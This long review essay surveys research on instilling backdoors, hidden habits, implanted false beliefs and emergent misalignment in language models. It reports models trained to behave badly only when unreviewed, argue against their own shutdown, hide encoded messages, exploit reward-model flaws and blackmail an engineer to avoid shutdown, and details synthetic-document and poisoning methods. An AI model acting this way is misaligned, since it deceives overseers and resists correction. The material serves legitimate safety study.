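Even a strange-looking backdoor requires little new learning, because training only has to connect a trigger the model can already distinguish to a behavior it can already produce. The model already represents every token it reads, so a rare string produces activations that almost nothing else produces. It can also already write German or gibberish when the backdoor calls for either.

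Such a connection can be very small. A single rank-1 change to a weight matrix could in principle implement the whole backdoor by responding to the direction that represents the trigger and adding the direction that produces the behavior.

This picture would also explain why the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. When the trigger is absent, the connection carries almost no signal and has almost no effect on the model's predictions, so training on ordinary text barely changes it. A poisoned document should therefore strengthen the connection by about the same amount whether it is mixed with a thousand ordinary documents or a million. Ordinary text still has some effect, since further training on it slowly weakened the German switch in Pythia.

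In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that even a single steering vector can teach a model to respond to a trigger. Without changing any weights, they trained the vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. They added the same vector to the model's activations just before the answer, whether or not the trigger was there. On new examples of the same kind, the model made the intended choice almost every time.

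Adding a constant vector can have a conditional effect because attention moves information between positions in the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger's position already happened to carry information that favored risk, and that the vector made the last position attend to it. Without the trigger, that information was absent. To test this, they restored the original attention queries, the numbers that determine what a position attends to, at the last position in every layer, and the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary, but it fits the idea that training mainly has to connect things the model already has.

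Wang and colleagues also trained single vectors that made the same model risk-seeking or cautious in general, so for this model a triggered attitude to risk needed no more trainable numbers than a general one. The model could identify a general attitude to risk in itself after being trained on it, but after training on the trigger it did poorly when asked whether it had a backdoor, with either a vector or an ordinary adapter.

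### Models with odd habits

In most backdoor experiments only the condition is odd, and the behavior is something the model could already do on request. Researchers who study how to detect hidden flaws have gone further and given models strange habits. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits. Some of the habits are familiar, such as flattery. Others have few if any models in human writing:

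- becoming more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects;
- giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and behaving normally with everyone else;
- hiding messages about the welfare of AI systems, written as character codes, in text that the model takes to be synthetic data.

Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each habit in two ways. They fine-tuned the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary and half from scenarios designed to bring out the habit, or on 40,000 documents that described the habit as something evaluators had observed in the model. Both methods used a rank-64 adapter and a single pass over the data. A few thousand conversations were enough to instill some very odd habits. But flattery and defending objects were trained with the same amounts of data, so we can't tell which of them could have been instilled with less.

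All 56 models showed their habits more strongly than the original Llama did, even after further training to stop them from admitting to the habits. But doing so more strongly than the original is a low bar, and some habits were weak. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 versions based on the smaller model Qwen3-14B against a standard, set in advance, for how clearly a habit had to show. Only seven met it.

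Kane and colleagues also trained five models of their own, based on Qwen3-8B, to misbehave only when the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) implied that nobody would review the answers. One model left out obvious safety warnings, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each model's training set had about 7,200 examples, most of them showing good behavior. They then tried ten ways to elicit the bad behavior without the trigger, but none produced it noticeably more often than in control models that had never learned it. So with enough contrasting examples, a model can learn to show a habit only when its trigger is present.

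### Cheap compared with what?

A few hundred or a few thousand examples is a small number in absolute terms, but the resource claim is about relative amounts. An arbitrary habit could take few resources to train in and still take several times as many as a natural one.

Kane and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of different habits on the same model. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B on each of three habits, updating only a random fraction of an adapter's parameters. The first habit was expressing distress, which Gemma already tends to do in long conversations. The others were answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Updating 5 percent of the parameters produced about as much distress as updating all of them, although in another of their experiments this took 15 to 25 percent. The other two habits took at least 25 percent.

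The gap was larger with Qwen3.6-35B. An earlier search had found prompts that led this model to say it had run code when it hadn't, but none that led it to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the adapter's parameters, training produced 64 percent of the full adapter's effect for false claims about running code and no effect for the other two behaviors.

The habits that were easiest to train in were those the particular model was already more likely to produce. How strange a habit looks to a person does not seem to explain the difference, since Gemma can write Greek, and human writing contains far more angry outbursts than false reports of having run code. This supports using the model's initial probability of a behavior as a measure of naturalness, though the comparison covers only two models and six habits. The difference can also be modest in absolute terms, as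 the full adapter was enough for all six.

### Personality changes and password rules

A behavior may be harder to train in if it depends on a condition. One researcher who has trained models in both ways reports that changing a model's personality, for instance by making it more helpful, takes much less data and training time than teaching it to give good answers only when the prompt contains a certain password. This is a report from experience, not a measured result, but there is a plausible reason for it.

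Suppose a trainer has 1,000 examples of cheerful answers. Every example pushes the weights toward cheerfulness, so the model can lower its loss by becoming more cheerful whatever the prompt says. Now suppose that 500 prompts contain a password and have good answers, while the other 500 have no password and have bad answers. The pushes toward better and worse answers largely cancel, and a model that ignores the password can do no better than give each kind of answer half the time. To lower its loss further, the model has to learn to detect the password and use it to determine how good its answer should be.

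Statistically, a personality change shifts a model's average output, while a password rule requires its output to correlate with its input. The distinction is not sharp, because some personalities are conditional. Someone who behaves well only when watched is a familiar character, and a pretrained model may already represent that character as a whole. The hidden habits that Kane and colleagues tied to a lack of review could have drawn on that representation.

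The pushes also cancel less in a typical backdoor experiment than in this example. The ordinary examples there mostly show the model doing what it would have done anyway, so at first they change little. The poisoned examples can make the behavior more common in general, and the ordinary ones start to matter when the behavior spreads to prompts without the trigger. If so, the extra data a trigger requires is mainly the contrasting examples that confine the behavior. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, they included one untriggered refusal for every poisoned example. A trainer would not need those refusals if the model were meant to comply every time.

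Models can learn a password rule from examples with and without the correct password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to answer well with a password and to imitate a weaker model without it. Most of the weak answers followed prompts with a wrong password, so the model had to learn which password was correct. Changing the correct password barely changed the results.

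*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tested six pairings of a model with a behavior, such as writing in capital letters or giving harmful financial advice. In all six, the correct password brought out much more of the behavior than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered forms of the correct one.

However, a model can learn a looser rule than the trainer intended. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used the same method with about 1,500 training examples per model, a quarter of them showing good behavior. The password worked in five of six cases. But on one Qwen model close misspellings also worked, on a Gemma model almost any variant did, and on an OLMo model the instruction worked with no password at all. In both studies, the prompts also included an English instruction that the behavior should occur only when the password was present, so the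 models had more help than examples alone would have given them.

We would expect this kind of imprecision if the model detects a trigger by a direction in its activations. A misspelled password shares some tokens and associations with the correct one, so it partly activates the detector. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers correlational evidence for this from two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts brought back a trained behavior when they produced internal states similar to those in training, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied harmful behavior to an invented token and found that the behavior often appeared even when the prompt negated the condition or replaced the token with an English synonym.

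A model thus seems to need much less training to learn that a trigger matters than to learn exactly which inputs count as the trigger. A developer who wanted a goal to apply under one precise condition would have to do the extra training.

### Meaningful and meaningless conditions

A fair test of how much harder a behavior is to learn when its condition is arbitrary would attach the same behavior to a meaningful condition and to a meaningless one. The closest experiment is in *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws, which can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In each run they put a single system prompt before every training example, then tested the model without it.

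When the training prompt described the assistant as malicious, or said that its code often contained subtle errors, the model gave far fewer harmful answers once the prompt was removed. Removing the prompt did not have this effect when it was a nonsense string, or when it was in plain English but mentioned only writing code and not the errors. The bad behavior therefore became largely conditional on a prompt only if the prompt made that behavior likely before training began.

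Tan, Woodruff and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the examples are. If the prompt already leads the model to expect flawed code, training on the examples causes little change in its behavior elsewhere. A nonsense string creates no such expectation. Every example also contained the string, so nothing in the data showed that the behavior should stop without it.

A nonsense trigger did work when the training data included contrasting examples. In another run, 6,000 examples of flawed code contained a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code did not, and the resulting model gave harmful answers mainly when the trigger was present. A suitable meaningful condition needed no contrasting examples in these experiments. The nonsense trigger probably needs far fewer than 6,000, since nobody looked for the minimum, and Souly and colleagues' Llama model needed only 100 for a simpler behavior.

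A model can even learn a meaningful trigger that no trainer chose or wanted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned and was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Afterward, it gave no misaligned answers in standard tests, but it still gave a substantial number when the system prompt was about coding.

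*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of trigger more broadly, in over 1,000 evaluations. Some of the models gave slanted answers whenever a certain topic came up, and others only when the prompt also contained particular tokens. Both kinds of trigger could produce a slant, but topics generally worked better for a negative one, and neither kind worked well for a positive one. The choice of behavior therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of trigger. The two kinds of trigger were also planted by different methods, so it is hard to attribute the difference in results to meaning alone.

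None of these studies measured how many more examples a model needs to learn a behavior with an arbitrary trigger than without one. A simple experiment could settle this by training the same model to switch to German always, when the topic is cooking, or when the prompt contains a nonsense phrase, and recording how many examples each version needs to reach the same accuracy. The results so far suggest that the nonsense phrase would need the most examples, perhaps several times as many as the unconditional switch, but still no more than a few hundred. This experiment would only test how hard it is to attach an odd condition to something the model can already do, not how hard it is to instill a goal for which the model has no ready-made concept.

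## Teaching a model a new concept before training on it

If a pretrained model lacks the concept a goal depends on, a developer could first train it on text that explains the concept, then train it to act on the concept. If the first step takes little training, the missing concept makes the goal only slightly harder to instill. Researchers have tried the first step with false facts, invented characters and made-up words.

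### Synthetic document fine-tuning

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that all treat some claim as true. AuditBench used it as one of its two ways of instilling odd habits. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts, in four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences. For the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, this could include what the extra heat does to the crust.
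2. Have a language model list types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then think up specific documents of each type, write them and revise them.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict all this text, as in pretraining, except for the tag.

The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Because the tag comes before every synthetic document, the model can learn to predict text about oven temperatures after the tag rather than everywhere.

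For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all, for about $80. They then trained a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually for one claim at a time.

The documents have to be varied. When Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, the model answered direct questions about the claim roughly as well, but did much worse on tests of whether it used the claim when reasoning about other things. Repeating a definition seems to teach a model to recite it, which is not enough for a concept that is supposed to guide behavior.

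### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, which they sorted into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example | What the model knew before |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing, because its training data ended earlier |
| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the opposite |
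| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science that rules the claim out |

They first tested whether the model used a claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted claims, though less reliably when the claims were egregiously false. A false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

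Stating the claim in a system prompt also worked well on these tests, but models that knew the claim only from a prompt often gave it up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, asked it to find the errors in a passage, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on the documents mostly kept the claim under these challenges, except for some egregious claims. Reasoning for longer made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

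The false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law was only partly implanted. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the models' activations, to tell true statements from false ones using 200 general-knowledge questions. For most implanted claims, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The most egregious claims were again the exception.

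In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction in the activations could separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 real facts that they had not implanted. They always tested a probe on a claim left out of its training data. The probes missed all of the after-cutoff falsehoods and three of the five before-cutoff ones, but they generally caught the less plausible claims. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probes caught. One probe relied partly on how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text does.

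### From a concept to a behavior

Once a model has the new concept, a developer still has to attach behavior to it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, studied this with invented characters, including Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. They trained two models, with 9 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 1,000 documents about Quanquer mixed with web text. Afterward, neither model expressed any interest in conquest when asked about its aims.

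The second stage of training used 1,000 questions and answers that expressed an interest in quantum mechanics and never mentioned conquest. The models then began to say that their goal was to subjugate humanity. Across three characters and both models, the trait that the second stage left out appeared in 23 to 93 percent of test answers. The same second stage did not bring out the trait in models that had never seen the documents.

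So the documents had given the models a combination of traits that they would not otherwise have linked, and examples of one trait were enough to bring out the other. Training the smaller model on a similar but different trait, such as an interest in chemistry, brought out the missing trait in at most 10 percent of answers. Some of this selectivity may come from the documents themselves, because for one character the instructions for writing them stated that anyone with a different favorite animal would also have a different favorite tree. The test also used only ten questions per trait and measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show that they would work toward conquest.

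*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) used the same two steps to train a more complicated goal into a Claude Haiku model. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning. The documents described 52 flaws that the researchers had invented. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. Further training encouraged the model to exploit most of these flaws but left out five, to test whether it would exploit those too.

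Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. After training the model on the documents, they used preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Answers that exploited more of the flaws counted as better. The model became more likely to exploit both the flaws covered by this training and the five left out, which only the documents had described, so it had learned something more general than separate habits.

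This carryover did not occur when Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the better answers. Instead, the model exploited the five remaining flaws less often than before. The researchers suspect that some of the example answers passed up an opportunity to exploit one of these flaws, so imitating them taught the model to do the same. Preference training would not teach this, because both answers in a pair passed up the same opportunity.

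Llama also made little use of new flaws it learned about only from news articles in its prompt. It was only slightly more likely to follow a preference described as a reward model's than the same preference described as someone else's. In the original Haiku model, training had widened this difference by 11 percentage points.

The new part of this goal was the list of flaws. Trying to please whoever grades your work is a familiar motive, and the pretrained model presumably already represented it.

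### Giving an invented word a meaning

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that a meaningful prompt during training can keep bad behavior from spreading to other situations, but a nonsense string can't do this without contrasting examples. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested whether documents could first give an invented token the necessary meaning. In the documents, the token named a mode in which AI systems may misbehave so that researchers can study them, and AI systems behaved well outside this mode.

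The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter pretrained model, Nemotron 3 Super, on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then used 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the token to teach it to chat. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of dangerous advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the special mode.

When tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same prompts but had never seen the documents. On broader tests of bad behavior, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, still carried over. The documents had therefore given the token a meaning that changed the effect of later training.

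Some of the effect did not depend on that meaning. In other versions of the documents, the token made AI systems talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These versions still lowered the rate of dangerous advice by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for the documents about misbehavior. On the broader tests, the reductions were 13 and 20 points, respectively. But when reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice, only the documents about misbehavior helped. The most varied set of them kept the behavior from spreading in every run.

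In this experiment, training on hundreds of millions of tokens of documents worked no better than a few familiar words. With 10 million tokens of documents, the invented token had little effect. Results were best at 300 million and worse again at 1.8 billion, possibly because so many examples of misbehavior obscured the condition attached to them. A plain English system prompt telling the model that it deliberately gives harmful advice needed no documents, yet it worked better against dangerous advice and about as well on the broader tests. The invented token may also have ended up close to existing concepts, since telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the token, raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21 to 51 percent.

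A model can learn a new word from far less text if the word stands for something it can already do. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) left all of Gemma 3 4B's parameters unchanged and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, using 2,100 examples per word. For one word, the prompts asked for the kind of answer the word named, and the example answers were full of flattery.

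For seven such features, the new word closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal answers and the examples. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, had another model summarize its replies, and put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. This closed 83 percent of the gap, so the new words mostly named features that existing words could also elicit.

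Hewitt and colleagues also trained a new word for a concept with no everyday name. The word stood for answers to which the stronger model Gemini assigns a higher probability than to Gemma's usual answer. To study how new words combine, they trained it together with words for "short" and "containing numbers". The unnamed concept was much harder to learn, so they gave the examples of it alone ten times the weight. The new word then produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a prompt with five examples.

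However, the word for "short" produced them 72 percent of the time, so the model may have learned mainly to be brief. It did learn something more, since when the new word was added to a request for numbers, Gemini assigned a higher probability to 24 percent of the answers, up from 10 percent, while the share of short answers did not rise.

A concept taught with documents may also fade. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model trained on questions and answers scored 40 percent. The comparison favors the documents, which provided about 27 times as many training tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples of ordinary instruction training. The invented token kept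 its meaning through 200,000 conversations, but its documents contained nearly 60 times as much text.

### Missing concepts and contradicted ones

The four classes of false claims allow a rough comparison between missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge. Before training, the model had no knowledge of the after-cutoff events, whereas the egregious claims contradicted much of its existing knowledge. After training, the after-cutoff claims were indistinguishable from real knowledge, while the egregious ones remained fragile. Part of this difference existed before training, because most of the after-cutoff claims were that some surprising event had not happened, which the model already treated as plausible.

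Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions predicted how well training would instill the claim. It accounted for about 60 percent of the variation on most of the tests. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Probability before training was a useful guide for beliefs, as it was for memorized texts and odd habits.

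Less plausible claims also needed more data. Slocum and colleagues compared training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically began to accept the claims somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, it gave the false answer to most direct questions about before-cutoff and subtle claims, while its acceptance of egregious claims kept rising as documents were added. For the plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked just as well. For one egregious claim, the share of answers that agreed with it was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 percent after training repeatedly on 2,000.

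The number of trainable parameters mattered less. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it implanted the claims strongly too.

Slocum and colleagues added a note to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The note weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, which it had reason to doubt, but had little or no effect on its belief in the others.

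Missing knowledge is not always the easier case, though. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any claim in a special field of its prompt as true. They used documents about up to 10,000 false claims, then tested the model on new ones. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on a new claim rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims, and to 86 percent after 10,000. But the training worked less well for egregious claims and for claims about events after the model's training cutoff. Because the model had no information about those events, it tended to cite the prompt as its source instead of treating the claim as its own knowledge. A gap in a model's knowledge seems easy to fill by training on documents but harder to fill with a description in the prompt.

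All the new concepts in these experiments also combined concepts the model already had, such as Indonesia and trade blocs, aliens and quantum mechanics, or safety testing and quarantine. The evidence therefore suggests that a developer can supply a missing concept if they can explain it in ordinary words, but it has little bearing on goals that nobody can describe. Teaching a false fact took a few million tokens. Teaching the invented token took far more, and the result was still imprecise.

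Conflict with what a model already knows looks like the greater obstacle, since 40,000 documents were not enough to make a model consistently reject Newton's law of gravity. Swapped labels were also harder for models to learn than meaningless ones. If this holds for goals, comfort with being shut down may be harder to instill than an arbitrary quirk, because so many writers assume that thinking beings want to survive. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, not values. Writers nearly all agree about gravity but agree much less about what is worth wanting, so a developer may meet less resistance when changing a model's values.

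## When narrow training produces a broad change of character

Several behaviors can fit the same training examples. A developer may want the model to learn one of them, but the model may learn another that is closer to something it already represents. Training then looks successful even though the model has learned the wrong behavior. In the best-studied case, models were trained on harmful examples from a single subject, and many of them became harmful in general, as if they had taken on a new character.

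### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code that contained security flaws. When asked afterward whether it was aligned with human values, the model answered no, and it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers discovered this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned habits, and named it *emergent misalignment*.

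Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
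| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. For Qwen3-235B, secure code caused a drop about a third as large, so part of the effect came from training on code in general.

The loss of earlier safety training can't fully explain the change, because it also appears in models that never had that training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models that had never been turned into assistants. When the chat format labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", 58 percent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6 percent after secure code. When it labeled both speakers as users, the rates were only 5.6 and 1.6 percent, so most of the change depended on the model answering as an assistant.

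Betley and colleagues concluded from their control datasets that the examples must implicitly convey malicious intent. Flawed code would convey much less of it if a user had asked for the flaws, say to teach a security class.

### Training the narrow behavior on purpose

In July 2025, researchers asked why training teaches a model to be harmful in general when the examples only require it to be harmful about one subject. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

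Next, they tried to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With even fewer bad examples, it learned neither behavior well.

What worked was a *KL penalty*, a training term that punishes a model for changing its output probabilities on chosen inputs. (KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.) The team had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a similar one about another subject, such as finance, with both a good and a bad answer. Training then minimized

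loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

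The penalty probably worked better than good examples because it carries more information. A chat model already gives good financial advice, so training it on another example changes it little. The KL penalty also covers bad answers, so it registers any rise in the probability of bad financial advice, even before the model gives any.

A weak penalty could produce a model that only looked narrow. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers multiplied its trained parameters by a larger factor. The model had learned the general behavior, but too weakly for it to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty stayed narrow under the same scaling, and the researchers used those for their comparisons.

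The researchers trained both narrow and general versions with a single steering vector, with a rank-1 adapter and with a rank-32 adapter, each at one layer of the model. Even one steering vector could produce the narrow behavior, so a lack of trainable parameters does not explain why ordinary training failed to find it.

### Comparing the two solutions

The team first compared the loss each solution reached on the bad medical advice for a given size of change to the model, which they varied by multiplying the trained parameters by a range of factors. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's. Being harmful about everything therefore fit the medical examples better than being harmful only about medicine.

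They then tested how well each solution withstood noise. They replaced the trained parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x, and ε sets how much of it to add. At every noise level and in all three set-ups, the narrow solution's loss rose faster. Some of this may follow from the first result. If y is as long as x, as the formula suggests, then a larger solution also receives more noise in absolute terms.

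Finally, they removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on the medical examples. The models became generally misaligned. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually moved it to the narrow solution.

The narrow solution was trained with an extra constraint, which normally raises the loss on the original examples, so the loss comparison is less surprising than it sounds. The reversal is stronger evidence, because the model would have stayed narrow if the narrow solution were a stable stopping point for ordinary training.

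In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a stopping point without using a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on other subjects. On test sets of at least 200 questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 4 points out of 100. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted its narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it became.

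The July 2025 team also sometimes reached the narrow solution by training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 adapter. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Why a condition might raise the loss

The condition adds very little to the program's length, perhaps 20 bits to pick out "medical" from a million concepts. But every training example is medical, so a model that learns the condition predicts the examples no better than one that ignores it. It can predict them worse if it sometimes fails to recognize a medical question.

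One of the researchers suggested that such failures explain the higher loss. Because the loss is logarithmic, one badly missed answer can outweigh many good predictions. In a simplified case, each example is a single choice between good and bad advice. A generally harmful model always gives the bad advice a probability of 90 percent, for a loss of 0.15 bits per example. A narrow model recognizes 97 percent of the questions as medical and gives the bad advice a probability of 95 percent on those. It misses the other 3 percent and gives the bad advice a probability of 0.1 percent on them. The narrow model gives the bad advice a higher probability on average, about 92 percent, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.37 bits.

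Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, but the argument requires only that they have some doubt. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and the training data doesn't show whether to give bad advice on dental questions. A narrow model that is 95 percent sure a question is medical still has to hedge, which a model that is always harmful doesn't have to do. If this is right, the narrow model should be less confident in its bad advice when a question is less clearly medical. The researchers had not tested this prediction.

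The hypothesis also doesn't explain why one change to the model should produce both bad medical advice and extremist politics. The two probably go together in human writing, where someone who deliberately gives dangerous advice is more likely to be malicious in general than to be decent in every other way. Marks and colleagues argue that models learn such characters as wholes. The way the data was made may also have contributed, because GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and something like that instruction may be easier for a model to learn than a rule about which subjects to give bad advice on.

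In Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' experiment, contrasting examples taught the model to be harmful when a nonsense trigger appeared, but the harm still extended beyond code.

### How firm is the evidence?

Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment depends on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, which produced broad misalignment. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove it, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed.

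Rao and colleagues traced this apparent cure to answer length. Their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. But their correction mainly affects the claim that a few good examples cure a model permanently. It doesn't explain away the misalignment that the first stage produced.

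Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment also varies by question, with a model's average harmlessness score as low as 73 out of 100 on one question and 99 on another. The model's activations on a question before the harmful training accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the differences in later scores. The researchers also made two training sets from real people's answers to chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Both produced some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. Malicious intent may therefore not be necessary for the effect, though it may make it much stronger.

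It is also uncertain whether the model adopts a new character intact. Costa and Vicente had models fill in a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, 19 percent of GPT-4o's answers were at one end of the scale or the other. This rose to 73 percent after training on insecure code and 48 percent after training on secure code. All four models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training damages a model's ability to play characters, as well as shifting it toward a darker character. But training on secure code produced most of the same loss of consistency, so much of that damage isn't specific to harmful training.

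How far the misalignment spreads also depends on the task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built twelve training sets, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another. A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject also tutored harmfully in the others, while training on harmful critiques had much less effect on tutoring. Most earlier tests changed the subject but kept the task the same, so they may have made the effect look more general than it is.

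In another experiment, Askin and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Small on artificial sequences with no human meaning. Each prompt had two valid kinds of answer, such as the first or the last step of a sequence. They then trained the model to give the first kind for every combination of subject and task, and finally to give the second kind for only one combination. The second kind of answer spread to other combinations, most of all to those with a similar task. Neither kind of answer is good or evil, so a model can generalize broadly from narrow training even when there is no human character for it to adopt. Training the model to give the first kind of answer everywhere may have created a common switch that the last stage reversed.

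### When training stays too narrow

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tried to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

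The researchers began with about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the model resisted the temptation. They then generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the prompt before training. In a third, quite different dataset, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave.

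| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
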